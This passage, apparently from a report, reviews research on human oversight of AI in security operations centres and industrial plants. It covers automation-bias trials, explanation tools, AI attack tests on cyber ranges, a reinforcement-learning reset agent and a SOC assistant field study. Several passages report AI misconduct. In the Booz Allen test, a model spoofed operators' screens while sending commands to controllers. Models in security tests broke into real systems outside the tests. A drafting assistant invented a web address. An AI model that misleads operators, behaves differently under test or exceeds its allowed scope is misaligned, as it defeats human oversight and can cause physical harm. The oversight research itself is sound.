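The kind of mistake mattered most. Participants caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Since every participant saw suggestions, the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made alone. Crowd workers reading emissions tables also differ greatly from analysts protecting their employer's network. The result about effort is still useful for designing a SOC's screens. If an analyst can accept the AI's verdict with one click but has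 to fill in a form to reject it, the form will probably reduce both justified and unjustified rejections.

### Security analysts checking phishing verdicts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested 167 professional security analysts on a routine SOC task, deciding whether emails that employees report as suspicious are malicious. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the AI agent in the trial.

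Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations, and a control group of 52 worked without them. Another 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but did not know that an AI system had sorted them. The agent had made no mistakes on the original sample, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email that the agent labeled malicious and one malicious email that it labeled harmless.

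| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict and reached the same conclusion | Control group reaching that conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough that they could be due to chance. The analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, so they were not simply approving the agent's alarms. But a "harmless" verdict shifted their judgments by 21 percentage points when it was right and by 29 when it was wrong, so they apparently had little ability to tell when the agent's reassurance was wrong.

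The analysts still had good reason to rely on the agent, because Bono had told them that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct. In 1,000 such verdicts, 950 would be right and 50 wrong. At the rates in the table, seeing the verdicts would prevent about 200 false alarms (950 × 0.21) and cause about 15 more missed attacks (50 × 0.29). The trial awarded four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless email, so the analysts gained under its scoring. They would lose overall if a missed attack were more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is easy to imagine for an email that steals an administrator's password.

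At the time of the trial, Microsoft's product closed emails that it judged harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono argues that the results support this, because analysts mostly agree with the agent and reviewing these emails takes time. The strength of this argument depends on the agent's accuracy. If the agent recognises 80 out of 100 malicious emails, which Bono gives as close to Microsoft's internal measurements, analysts will confirm about 70 of those 80 and never see the other 20. Reviewing those 20 would recover about 11 more, for a total of 81, compared with the 79% that the control group found unaided. Human review was much less effective in practice than in theory, but it still caught about half of the attacks that the agent had cleared.

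Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute on the original sample, and about three times as many under less favourable assumptions. In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to automatic closure, which saved analysts the time of reviewing emails that the agent had cleared.

### Other professions and the effect of expertise

Some evidence supports the common view that professionals are less prone to automation bias than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used crowd workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker among experts doing work that resembled their own, and all four studies that did not find it had such participants. Bono's analysts are a counterexample, since they were professionals doing familiar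 work and earned more for accuracy.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks in about 8% of cases, compared with 18% for the general public. In the national security tasks of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), people's tendency to switch to an adviser's answer rose with their background in AI, then fell among those with the most.

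Experts can also do worse with AI than without it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

Few experiments have studied SOC analysts themselves. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there are few studies of how confidence displays and similar signals affect analysts' decisions. The effect of time pressure is another gap. Bono's trial could not isolate it because every group was rewarded for speed. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied more on an AI system's suggestion when they had less time, but that work did not involve security alerts.

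### Control-room operators in simulators

The control-room experiments used either engineering students in simplified simulators or licensed nuclear crews in full-scale ones. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Participants had to keep the plant safe for 18 minutes, until a field worker repaired the fault.

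In an alarm flood, a group that saw alarms sorted by importance let the reactor reach a dangerous temperature less often than a group that saw them all. If sorting had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the sorted-alarm group adjusted the cooling less precisely, and sorting did not change the error rate in two easier scenarios with few alarms. Amazu and colleagues compared the groups in 31 ways, so chance alone would probably produce one or two apparent effects. Several measures improved together in the alarm flood, which makes it more likely that sorting really helped there.

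AI advice can also help trainees handle plant faults. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, split 47 participants into groups with and without an AI adviser, again in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They reported that the adviser reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the plant's state. They also summarise a nuclear experiment with 32 graduate students in which a support system cut errors and decision time by 25% each. Both results concern useful advice, and a tool that helps people handle a stuck valve could still mislead them when its diagnosis is wrong.

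Researchers have disputed for longer how well people take over after automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their earlier analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but that people coped worse when it failed and knew less about what was going on. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Hardly any of the participants were real operators in realistic settings.

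In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator as they followed plant procedures with different degrees of automation. More automation improved the crews' awareness, and their handling of failures did not get measurably worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

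In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the fault was in the plant rather than the automation. A valve stuck open, but the computer that guided the crews through the procedure kept working correctly. With only eight crews in each condition, the study could also have missed a real decline. The first objection seems decisive for AI oversight, because the experiment shows that trained crews can handle a plant fault while using reliable automation, but not whether they would notice a wrong instruction from it.

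Licensed operators are harder to recruit for experiments than students. *Novices as models of expert operators* found that suitably adapted nuclear tasks placed comparable mental demands on students and experts. Students can therefore stand in for operators in studies of workload, but they may not judge automated recommendations as well, because recognising a bad one depends on knowing how the plant normally behaves.

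### How explanation tools work

Developers often respond to these problems by adding explanations. A feature-attribution tool estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Suppose a model estimates the probability of an attack when an accounts laptop connects at two in the morning to file servers it has never used. To keep the arithmetic short, the model uses only the hour and the choice of servers. The tool tries each combination, replacing an unusual value with a typical one:

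| Unusual inputs included | Model's estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Hour only | 15% |
| Servers only | 45% |
| Both | 85% |

The two inputs reinforce each other, so their separate effects depend on which one the tool adds first. A common method, Shapley values, takes the average over the possible orders:

- Hour: 10 points if added first and 40 if added second, an average of 25.
- Servers: 40 points if added first and 70 if added second, an average of 55.

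The explanation is then 5 + 25 + 55 = 85%, usually shown as a bar chart with the servers at the top. Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so practical tools estimate the averages from a sample or use shortcuts.

From this explanation, the analyst can see that the servers deserve attention first, but not whether the alert is real. If the laptop is running a new backup job, the model will give the same estimate and the tool will draw the same chart. The explanation will accurately show how the model reached a wrong conclusion, and the analyst will still have to find out about the backup job from another source.

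An interpretable model is one that people can read directly. For example, it might add two points for an unusual hour and four for unfamiliar servers, subtract five for a scheduled job, and recommend isolation at six points or more. An analyst can work out the result by hand and see that the model ignores, say, the finance department's late nights at the end of the year. Reviewers can look for faults before any alert arrives because the points table contains the whole rule, unlike a feature-attribution chart, which describes one decision. The rule has to stay small, because a table with 500 entries, though readable in principle, would in practice be almost as opaque as a model that people can't read directly.

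Language models can also explain their decisions in ordinary prose. These explanations are the easiest to read, but the stated reasoning may have little to do with what produced the decision, as Mitchell and colleagues warn about agents.

### Whether explanations help people find mistakes

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, summarise research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and other research in which explanations reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. A plausible reason is that people check when it takes little effort, and otherwise may treat the explanation mainly as a reason to agree.

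In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared four kinds of explanation on simulated security alerts. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each judged four alerts with each kind. Confidence displays showed how sure the AI was. Written rationales gave its reasons in two or three sentences. Counterfactual explanations described what would change the result, for example that the alert would have lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. The hybrid version showed a confidence bar that people could expand into a rationale.

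| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that participants read the written rationales quickly and that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals let people test the AI's logic, but they took the longest and felt the most demanding. The results do not separate the alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong, and no participant worked without an explanation. The results therefore suggest that some formats are better than others, but do not show that any of them helps people catch mistakes. The study is also small, as Rajhans acknowledges.

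*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear control room crews in a full-scale simulator. Displays that showed what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components, such as local controllers and protective functions, but not when it carried out whole procedures, which is more like the work of an AI agent. A later review, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), also found mixed results for a leading design framework, mostly in military tasks. Better displays sometimes improved performance or trust, but they had little or no effect on people's awareness of the situation.

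Much of this evidence fits the idea that explanations help when checking is easy. An operator can check a controller's reported action against one valve, but checking an entire procedure may take as long as carrying it out. In the annotation experiment, people caught most errors they could see by comparing two numbers, even without explanations, but caught few that required them to apply the rules again.

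Bono's results fit as well. If an agent calls an email malicious because a link leads to a fake login page, the analyst can check that page in seconds. A "harmless" verdict is harder to check, because the analyst has to rule out every way the email could be dangerous. But Bono had also told the analysts that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were more reliable than its "malicious" ones, and that alone was reason to question them less. The analysts also received verdicts and explanations together, so the effect of the explanations can't be isolated. A proper test would give analysts wrong verdicts with and without explanations, on both easy-to-check and hard-to-check alerts.

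The same weakness appears when a second AI system does the reviewing. Liu and Gao gave language models false notes about code and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Falsely stating that the code contained a safety check lowered detection by up to 19 percentage points, but a false claim that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. The experiment tested models, not people, but it matters to any SOC that plans to replace an analyst with another AI reviewer.

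### Remedies and their cost in time

The obvious remedies have performed poorly. Paying for accuracy made no difference in the annotation experiment. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making professional airline pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator, but this had no significant effect either. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots were also likely to remember seeing instrument readings that had not been there, so an analyst's memory of why they trusted an alert last week may be unreliable too.

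Training with real failures has a narrower benefit. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automatic alarm and diagnosis system. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms reduced errors of omission but not errors of commission. The trainees had learned that the system could miss faults, but they still trusted its diagnoses. Training for a SOC or control room would therefore have to include the kinds of mistake that staff need to catch, such as confident but wrong explanations.

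Deciding before seeing the AI's advice has better support. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, and Liu and Gao cite evidence that they reduce over-reliance. Siddique gives a theoretical reason from safety engineering. An engineer who lists a robot's hazards before consulting an AI system is not influenced by the system's assumptions about what counts as a hazard. The engineer may still drop a correct finding later because the AI's analysis did not include it, so deciding first protects the initial analysis better than the final decision.

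Having analysts judge an alert before they see the AI's verdict uses up time that the AI was supposed to save. Suppose an analyst needs three minutes to judge an alert alone and one minute to check an AI verdict. If the analyst judges first and then spends 30 seconds comparing the answers, they can handle about 17 alerts an hour instead of 60. During an attack, the intruder also gains two and a half minutes. This delay may be acceptable before isolating a server that a whole finance department uses, but it plainly isn't for every suspicious email.

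Measures that take less time bring smaller gains. In Rajhans's study, replacing a written rationale with a counterfactual added 4.5 seconds per alert, or 27%, and raised accuracy by seven percentage points. A few extra seconds would hardly matter in a real hour-long investigation, but people would probably need longer to explore what might have changed a more complicated decision.

### Rare failures over months

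In all these experiments, people encountered mistakes far more often than they would with a good AI system. More than half of the suggestions that counted in the annotation experiment were wrong, as were two of every 25 verdicts in Bono's trial. Researchers have little choice, because if an agent made one mistake in 1,000 decisions, Bono's 167 analysts together would have encountered about four.

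The sessions are also short. Beck and colleagues' participants spent about nine minutes on their ten tables, and the simulated reactor emergency lasted 18 minutes. An analyst who has seen an AI system get 5,000 alerts right may stop looking closely, which a first encounter with the system cannot reproduce. The skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose also take much longer than an afternoon to fade. These effects would make supervision worse in practice than in the laboratory. But people who use a system every day can also learn where it tends to fail, which newcomers cannot. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

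*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) shows that longer observation is possible. It followed analysts in a working SOC for four months while they had access to an AI companion. But the analysts chose whether to use it, and in everyday work nobody has a complete list of the AI mistakes they missed. A SOC could test whether its own analysts get better or worse at catching mistakes by occasionally adding to the normal queue a known attack wrongly marked "harmless", then comparing how many they catch in the first month and the twelfth.

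## Tests of AI agents in simulated networks and industrial test beds

The time a supervisor has to intervene depends on how fast events move. Researchers measure that speed by running AI agents in test networks. A cyber range is a simulated network where an agent can attack or defend without harming anyone, and an industrial test bed adds real controllers and machinery. Tests of attacking agents show how little time defenders may have, and tests of defending agents show how well software might use that time.

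### Sixteen minutes to a control network

The US consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested attacks by AI models on an isolated industrial test bed in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The test bed represented a manufacturing plant, according to *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026). Its hundreds of IT and OT devices were arranged in layered zones, as in a working factory, and included real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. Staff told the models where the parts of the network began and ended, but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment.

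The models met every objective across eight scenarios. In one run, a model that had broken through the outer edge of the network reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes (also reported in Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. The rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so the 16 minutes cover only the time a model needed to get into a position to do damage.

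A human response could easily take longer than 16 minutes. Suppose a security tool flags the break-in after four minutes. An analyst opens the alert three minutes later, spends five minutes confirming it, and needs another five to get a manager's permission to disconnect the control network. By then, 17 minutes have passed. Sixteen minutes is also less than the 20 to 30 minutes in the guideline on operators' responses to plant alarms.

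The 16-minute time comes from a single run, so it shows what is possible but may not be typical. The models' methods were not new. Pogorelec writes that they mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, on equipment with default passwords, but that a single run combined work that used to take several specialists several days.

The plant's defences had some effect, but the models often found other ways to proceed. Firewalls, barriers between zones and protection software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting on another device blocked a remote motor start.

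One model also worked out that it could send commands to the controllers while showing false information on the operators' screens. An operator might then have plenty of time to intervene but not do so, because the screens would show a normal process.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises managed SOC services together with the Chantilly laboratory. Its earlier report on AI attackers, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), called for "machine-speed and counter-AI defense", and the trade publication ExecutiveBiz reports that the firm introduced the report alongside a product for misleading attackers' AI. This is no reason to dismiss the tests, but the firm defined the objectives and built the plant that the models attacked. No independent laboratory has yet repeated the 16-minute run on a different test bed.

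### A harder company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured AI attacks on simulated company networks, called ranges, of increasing difficulty. One of the earlier ranges, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps on a network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. AISI reported that a later version completed it in six of ten attempts and another range in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended.

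AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a much harder range, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models were given one objective, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, and had to work out how to achieve it.

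| OpenAI model | Successful runs on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

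Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. The network ran automatic protection software, but it had no SOC, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack. A misconfigured router also unintentionally let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and that the systems lacked the latest security updates.

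The simulated company had no real users or neglected old systems, which intruders often exploit, so the task may also have been harder than an attack on an ordinary company. AISI expects that better supporting software, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

A SOC that works around the clock would have plenty of time to respond to the median run, provided that someone noticed the attack. But if a company's analysts leave at six in the evening and return at eight the next morning, its network goes unwatched for 14 hours, and the fastest run would finish with more than eight hours to spare.

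AISI's attack times are also far longer than Booz Allen's. The two tests had different targets and starting points, and AISI's network was hardened. The speed of an AI attack therefore depends partly on the network under attack, so defenders have some influence over how much time they have.

### Why fast attacks press defenders to automate

At $168 a run, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 attempts on networks like Zero Energy. If each attempt raised 20 alerts and an analyst spent ten minutes on each alert, checking them all would take 200 hours. The attacker can buy more attempts within minutes, much faster than a SOC can hire and train more analysts.

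An organisation that expects such attacks has a reason to let software contain them without waiting for a manager. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its response to the Zero Energy results, the NCSC warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

In September 2026, however, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers and that automated defences would struggle to keep pace (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC's original post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), adds that defenders can still do much to make agents useful. One likely reason for the imbalance is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. A defending agent that crashes a server causes an outage for its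 own employer, whereas an attacking agent that crashes the same server may only have wasted one attempt.

Defenders can also respond to fast attacks without having AI choose the response. A fixed rule could cut the link between a plant's offices and its control network within seconds of a specified alarm, and any engineer could read that rule beforehand. Better barriers between zones could also slow the attacker. If they had stretched Booz Allen's 16 minutes to 40, the analyst and manager in the example would have finished with 23 minutes left. A learned agent is most useful when the evidence of an attack is ambiguous and the right response depends on how far the intruder has got.

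### An agent that decides when to reboot a process

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, tested such an agent at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. They built a software replica of a small industrial site with two water tanks. A PLC controls each tank, and staff supervise the PLCs from two HMIs and an engineering workstation. An attacker who already has access to the business network tries to reach these three machines and use them to tamper with the tanks.

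The agent cannot see the attacker. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts of network packets:

- one count of the traffic between the main parts of the network;
- three counts of the traffic between the business network and each supervisory machine;
- two counts of the traffic between each PLC and the supervisory machines.

The counts do not include the packets' contents, and ordinary work also changes the counts. For example, an engineer who loads a new program onto a PLC creates extra traffic that might look like an attack.

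After each set of counts, the agent chooses one of seven actions. It can do nothing, reset one of the three supervisory machines, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment, renews its passwords and changes its network address, which shuts the attacker out but can briefly interrupt production. No person approves the choice, and a person would have little time to do so because the agent makes a new decision every 30 seconds.

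### How the agent weighs an attack against a reboot

Le and Stadler trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which software improves its strategy by trial and error. The agent receives penalties rather than rewards, and training favours strategies with a low total penalty over 100 periods, or 50 minutes.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a supervisory machine | 0.2 per period |
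| Attacker has broken into it | 1.5 per period |
| Attacker has learned from it how to control the PLCs | 3.5 per period |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank process | 10 per period |
| Agent resets one supervisory machine | 2 |
| Agent resets one tank process | 3 |
| Agent resets everything | 12 |

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker has corrupted a tank process. Leaving it alone for one period has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than the loss of 3 from a reset. A rule based only on the next period would therefore reset the process only if the chance rose above 30%. But a corrupted process stays corrupted until someone resets it. Over five periods the expected loss from waiting is 10, so an agent that plans ahead has reason to act sooner.

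To make such judgements, the agent needs information about what network traffic looks like during an attack. Le and Stadler attacked the replica repeatedly and recorded 40,000 periods over 14 days. They calculated that measuring how traffic varies with every combination of network state and defensive action would have required about 100 million periods, or roughly 95 years, so they measured only how it varies with what the attacker is doing at the time. They then used the measurements in a much faster simulation, where the agent could train on millions of periods. Training took about an hour on a laptop processor.

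The most successful version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the site. One guess might be that the attacker has broken into the workstation, and another that the attacker has only scanned it. Every 30 seconds, the software moves each guess forward in time using a model of the site and the attacker, and gives more weight to guesses that fit the latest packet counts. If 400 of the 500 guesses then place the attacker inside the workstation, the agent sets the probability of a break-in there at 80%. A neural network, whose workings people cannot easily read, uses these probabilities to choose one of the seven actions.

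### Results on the replica

Le and Stadler tested the agent against three kinds of attacker. One targeted the tanks as quickly as possible, one explored the site first, and one avoided equipment that the agent had recently reset. Each test on the replica consisted of 20 attacks of 50 minutes each.

The version with 500 guesses had lower costs against all three attackers than versions that worked directly from the packet counts. In the simulation, it also beat a simple rule that reset equipment when the estimated cost of leaving it alone passed a threshold. Its costs came close to those of an idealised agent that could see everything the attacker did. As Le and Stadler had expected, it did less well on the replica than in the simulation, because the simulation only approximated the replica. A version that saw the last four sets of counts tended to do worse than one that saw only the latest.

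These results are encouraging for so few inputs, but they depend on information a real plant would not have. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the model the agent uses to update its guesses includes a description of how the attacker behaves. Le and Stadler did not study whether the agent works against other attacks or on other networks.

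Pogorelec also suggests a way to use the method while keeping a person in charge. A control-room screen could show the probability that an attacker has broken into each machine, and engineers could build it without reinforcement learning. An operator who saw an 80% probability for a workstation would decide whether a reboot was safe. The decision would take longer, but the operator would know things that packet counts don't show, such as whether the tank was nearly full.

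### The cost of a wrong reboot

In Le and Stadler's model, an unnecessary reset of a tank process carries a penalty of 3, the same as nine seconds with a corrupted process. They chose this figure to express the defender's priorities and did not measure it in a plant. The model also assumes that resets take effect immediately, although they acknowledge that real actions take time and have delayed effects.

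At a real waterworks, the tank would keep filling while its controller restarted. If the agent reset the HMI instead, the operator would lose sight of the process for a few minutes. In a plant where an interruption ruins a batch of product, the right figure might be 300 instead of 3. An agent certain of an attack would then be justified in resetting the process only if the reset prevented at least 30 periods, or 15 minutes, of corruption. If it thought an attack only 10% likely, the reset would have to prevent at least two and a half hours of corruption.

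This is more serious because attacks are rare. An agent that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If it wrongly reset a process in one of every 1,000 decisions, it would cause about three needless interruptions a day. The model's total penalty for all three would be smaller than its penalty for 30 seconds with a corrupted process, but plant managers would probably switch the agent off within a week.

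Every simulated episode and every test on the replica included an attacker, while a real site might go years without one. Le and Stadler report the total cost of each strategy, which does not separate necessary resets from unnecessary ones. Running the agent for several weeks on normal traffic and counting its resets would be a simple and very useful addition. Le and Stadler also left out operational safety, which limits what a defender may do, but plan to include it in future tests on an industrial test bed.

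### Agents that defend office networks

Researchers have applied similar methods to IT. Le and Stadler cite work that used reinforcement learning, game theory and language models, including their own 2025 study of CAGE-2, a simulated exercise in network defence. In another 2025 study, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu used a small language model to plan responses to incidents. IT is a safer place to try such agents because a mistaken reset usually does less harm in an office than in a plant.

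The phishing agent in Bono's trial is closer to everyday security work, but it sorts emails and does not isolate machines. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would decide whether to disconnect a finance server. That decision depends on what the server does for the business as well as on whether an attacker has reached it.

### What simulations leave out

The attack tests mostly measure how fast an agent moves when no one tries to stop it. AISI noted that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent that set off 50 alerts would have scored as well as one that set off none. AISI planned to add active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had protection software but no one to respond. An attacker who had to stay hidden would probably move more slowly, so the danger to a well-monitored network may be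 smaller than these times suggest. The times may also soon be out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time.

The tests also had no human operators. In Le and Stadler's replica, software generated the routine commands and engineering work at random intervals. No operator could object to a reset or begin a manual repair just as the agent rebooted the same controller. The tests therefore do not show whether a person and a defending agent would help or hinder each other in an emergency.

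The largest omission from the two tests is how much physical damage a wrong action would do before a plant's independent safety systems stopped it. The replica's tanks were computer programs, and the model used to train the agent represented each process only as normal or corrupted, with no water level and no limit on how long the process could safely run without control. Booz Allen's robotic arm was real, but it moved in a laboratory after a person had approved the movement.

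Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it, which makes their test behaviour a weaker guide to deployment.

Some signs of similar behaviour have appeared outside the laboratory. In May 2026 the industrial security company Dragos described an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations in which an attacker used commercial AI models to map networks and identify a system that might lead to water-sector equipment. Pogorelec reports that the AI reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed, but that there was no evidence of access to the control systems. Martin reports that during security tests that summer, models from four developers (OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic) also got into real systems outside the tests, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed login details. By late September software makers were issuing security updates at a record rate,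 but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

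## Field studies and surveys of AI in security teams and plants

Outside experiments, nobody has a list of an AI system's mistakes, so researchers have to judge supervision by what people keep or change in the system's output and how quickly they act on it.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, two doctoral students worked regular shifts as junior analysts in the SOC of a large university for about 14 months. They found that analysts spent much of each shift copying addresses from one system into another and waiting, and only a small part deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion.

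The students' team built an AI agent, the Companion, to do the copying and waiting. An analyst gives it a ticket number, and it checks whether outside services flag the suspicious address as malicious, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted the address, and traces that machine to its owner. It then drafts a closing report with a verdict and a recommended action. Its tools are read-only, so a bad run wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network. An analyst still has to close every ticket and take responsibility for the decision.

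The SOC's managers let only analysts with at least six months' experience use the tool, and these analysts were free to ignore it. From the end of April to the end of July 2026, six analysts used it on 108 tickets, 100 of which were handled by just three of them.

Analysts ran only three tickets through the Companion in the first four weeks, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Their caution was reasonable, because a language model can invent a lookup result that reads just like a real one. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each source's page, which the text-only model could not fabricate. By the last four weeks of measurement, analysts were using the Companion on almost half of the SOC's tickets. The researchers also changed the report layout during this period, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase. Still, the increase is consistent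 with the experiments on explanations, in which people checked an AI system's work more readily when checking was easy.

### What the reuse figures can show

Analysts reused at least part of the Companion's text in 91% of their closing reports. They agreed with its judgement less often, keeping its verdict on 67% of tickets and its recommended action on 69%. On the other 34 tickets they filed most of the draft but deleted the recommendation and proposed no action. The study's counts give the following breakdown of verdicts:

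| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts did not approve everything, and many of their changes had a sound basis. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" tickets that they closed as benign came from the same alert, about a service that gives outsiders access to a program on a private computer. Such a connection looks suspicious in isolation, but the analysts knew that students at this university often set them up on their own devices. The Companion had no tool for finding this out.

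The top row is harder to interpret. Analysts accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts, which may all have been correct, because most alerts in a SOC are harmless. But wrong reassurance misled professionals most in Bono's phishing trial, and if the Companion had cleared a real attack and the analyst had agreed, the ticket would look the same as one for a harmless alert.

The researchers argue that their observations ease concern about over-trust, partly because analysts caught mistakes. In one draft, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. An analyst asked where the address had come from and found that it was invented. However, the study could count only errors that somebody noticed, and analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on just 17 of the 108 tickets.

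High reuse could therefore result from good drafts or careless reading. The researchers suggest independent reassessment as a next step. A SOC could give the same tickets to experienced analysts who have not seen the drafts. Suppose they find that ten of the 108 drafts reached the wrong verdict. The reuse would mostly reflect quality if the original analysts had corrected nine of the ten, but over-reliance if they had filed eight unchanged. A similar check of tickets closed without the Companion would show how many mistakes the analysts make unaided.

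The time savings are also uncertain. The three main users said the Companion saved them time, and the researchers estimate a saving of 30% to 50%, but nobody had timed the manual work. Two of the users closed tickets in a median of 7.6 and 9.9 minutes, compared with their own earlier estimates of about 15 minutes and 10 to 20 minutes by hand. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes, which was within this analyst's estimate for complex tickets but well above the estimate of eight minutes for routine ones.

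Towards the end of the study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The remark is a compliment to the tool, but such reliance is also how the loss of skill that Bainbridge described would begin. The data cannot show whether that loss began, because they cover three months and come from people who had learned the job by hand.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

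The Companion could not carry out its own recommendations, but coding agents can edit files and run commands, sometimes on live servers. Their developers also have records of far more decisions than any SOC has. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that users let the agent run without any approvals more often as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's request and the point at which the agent stops.

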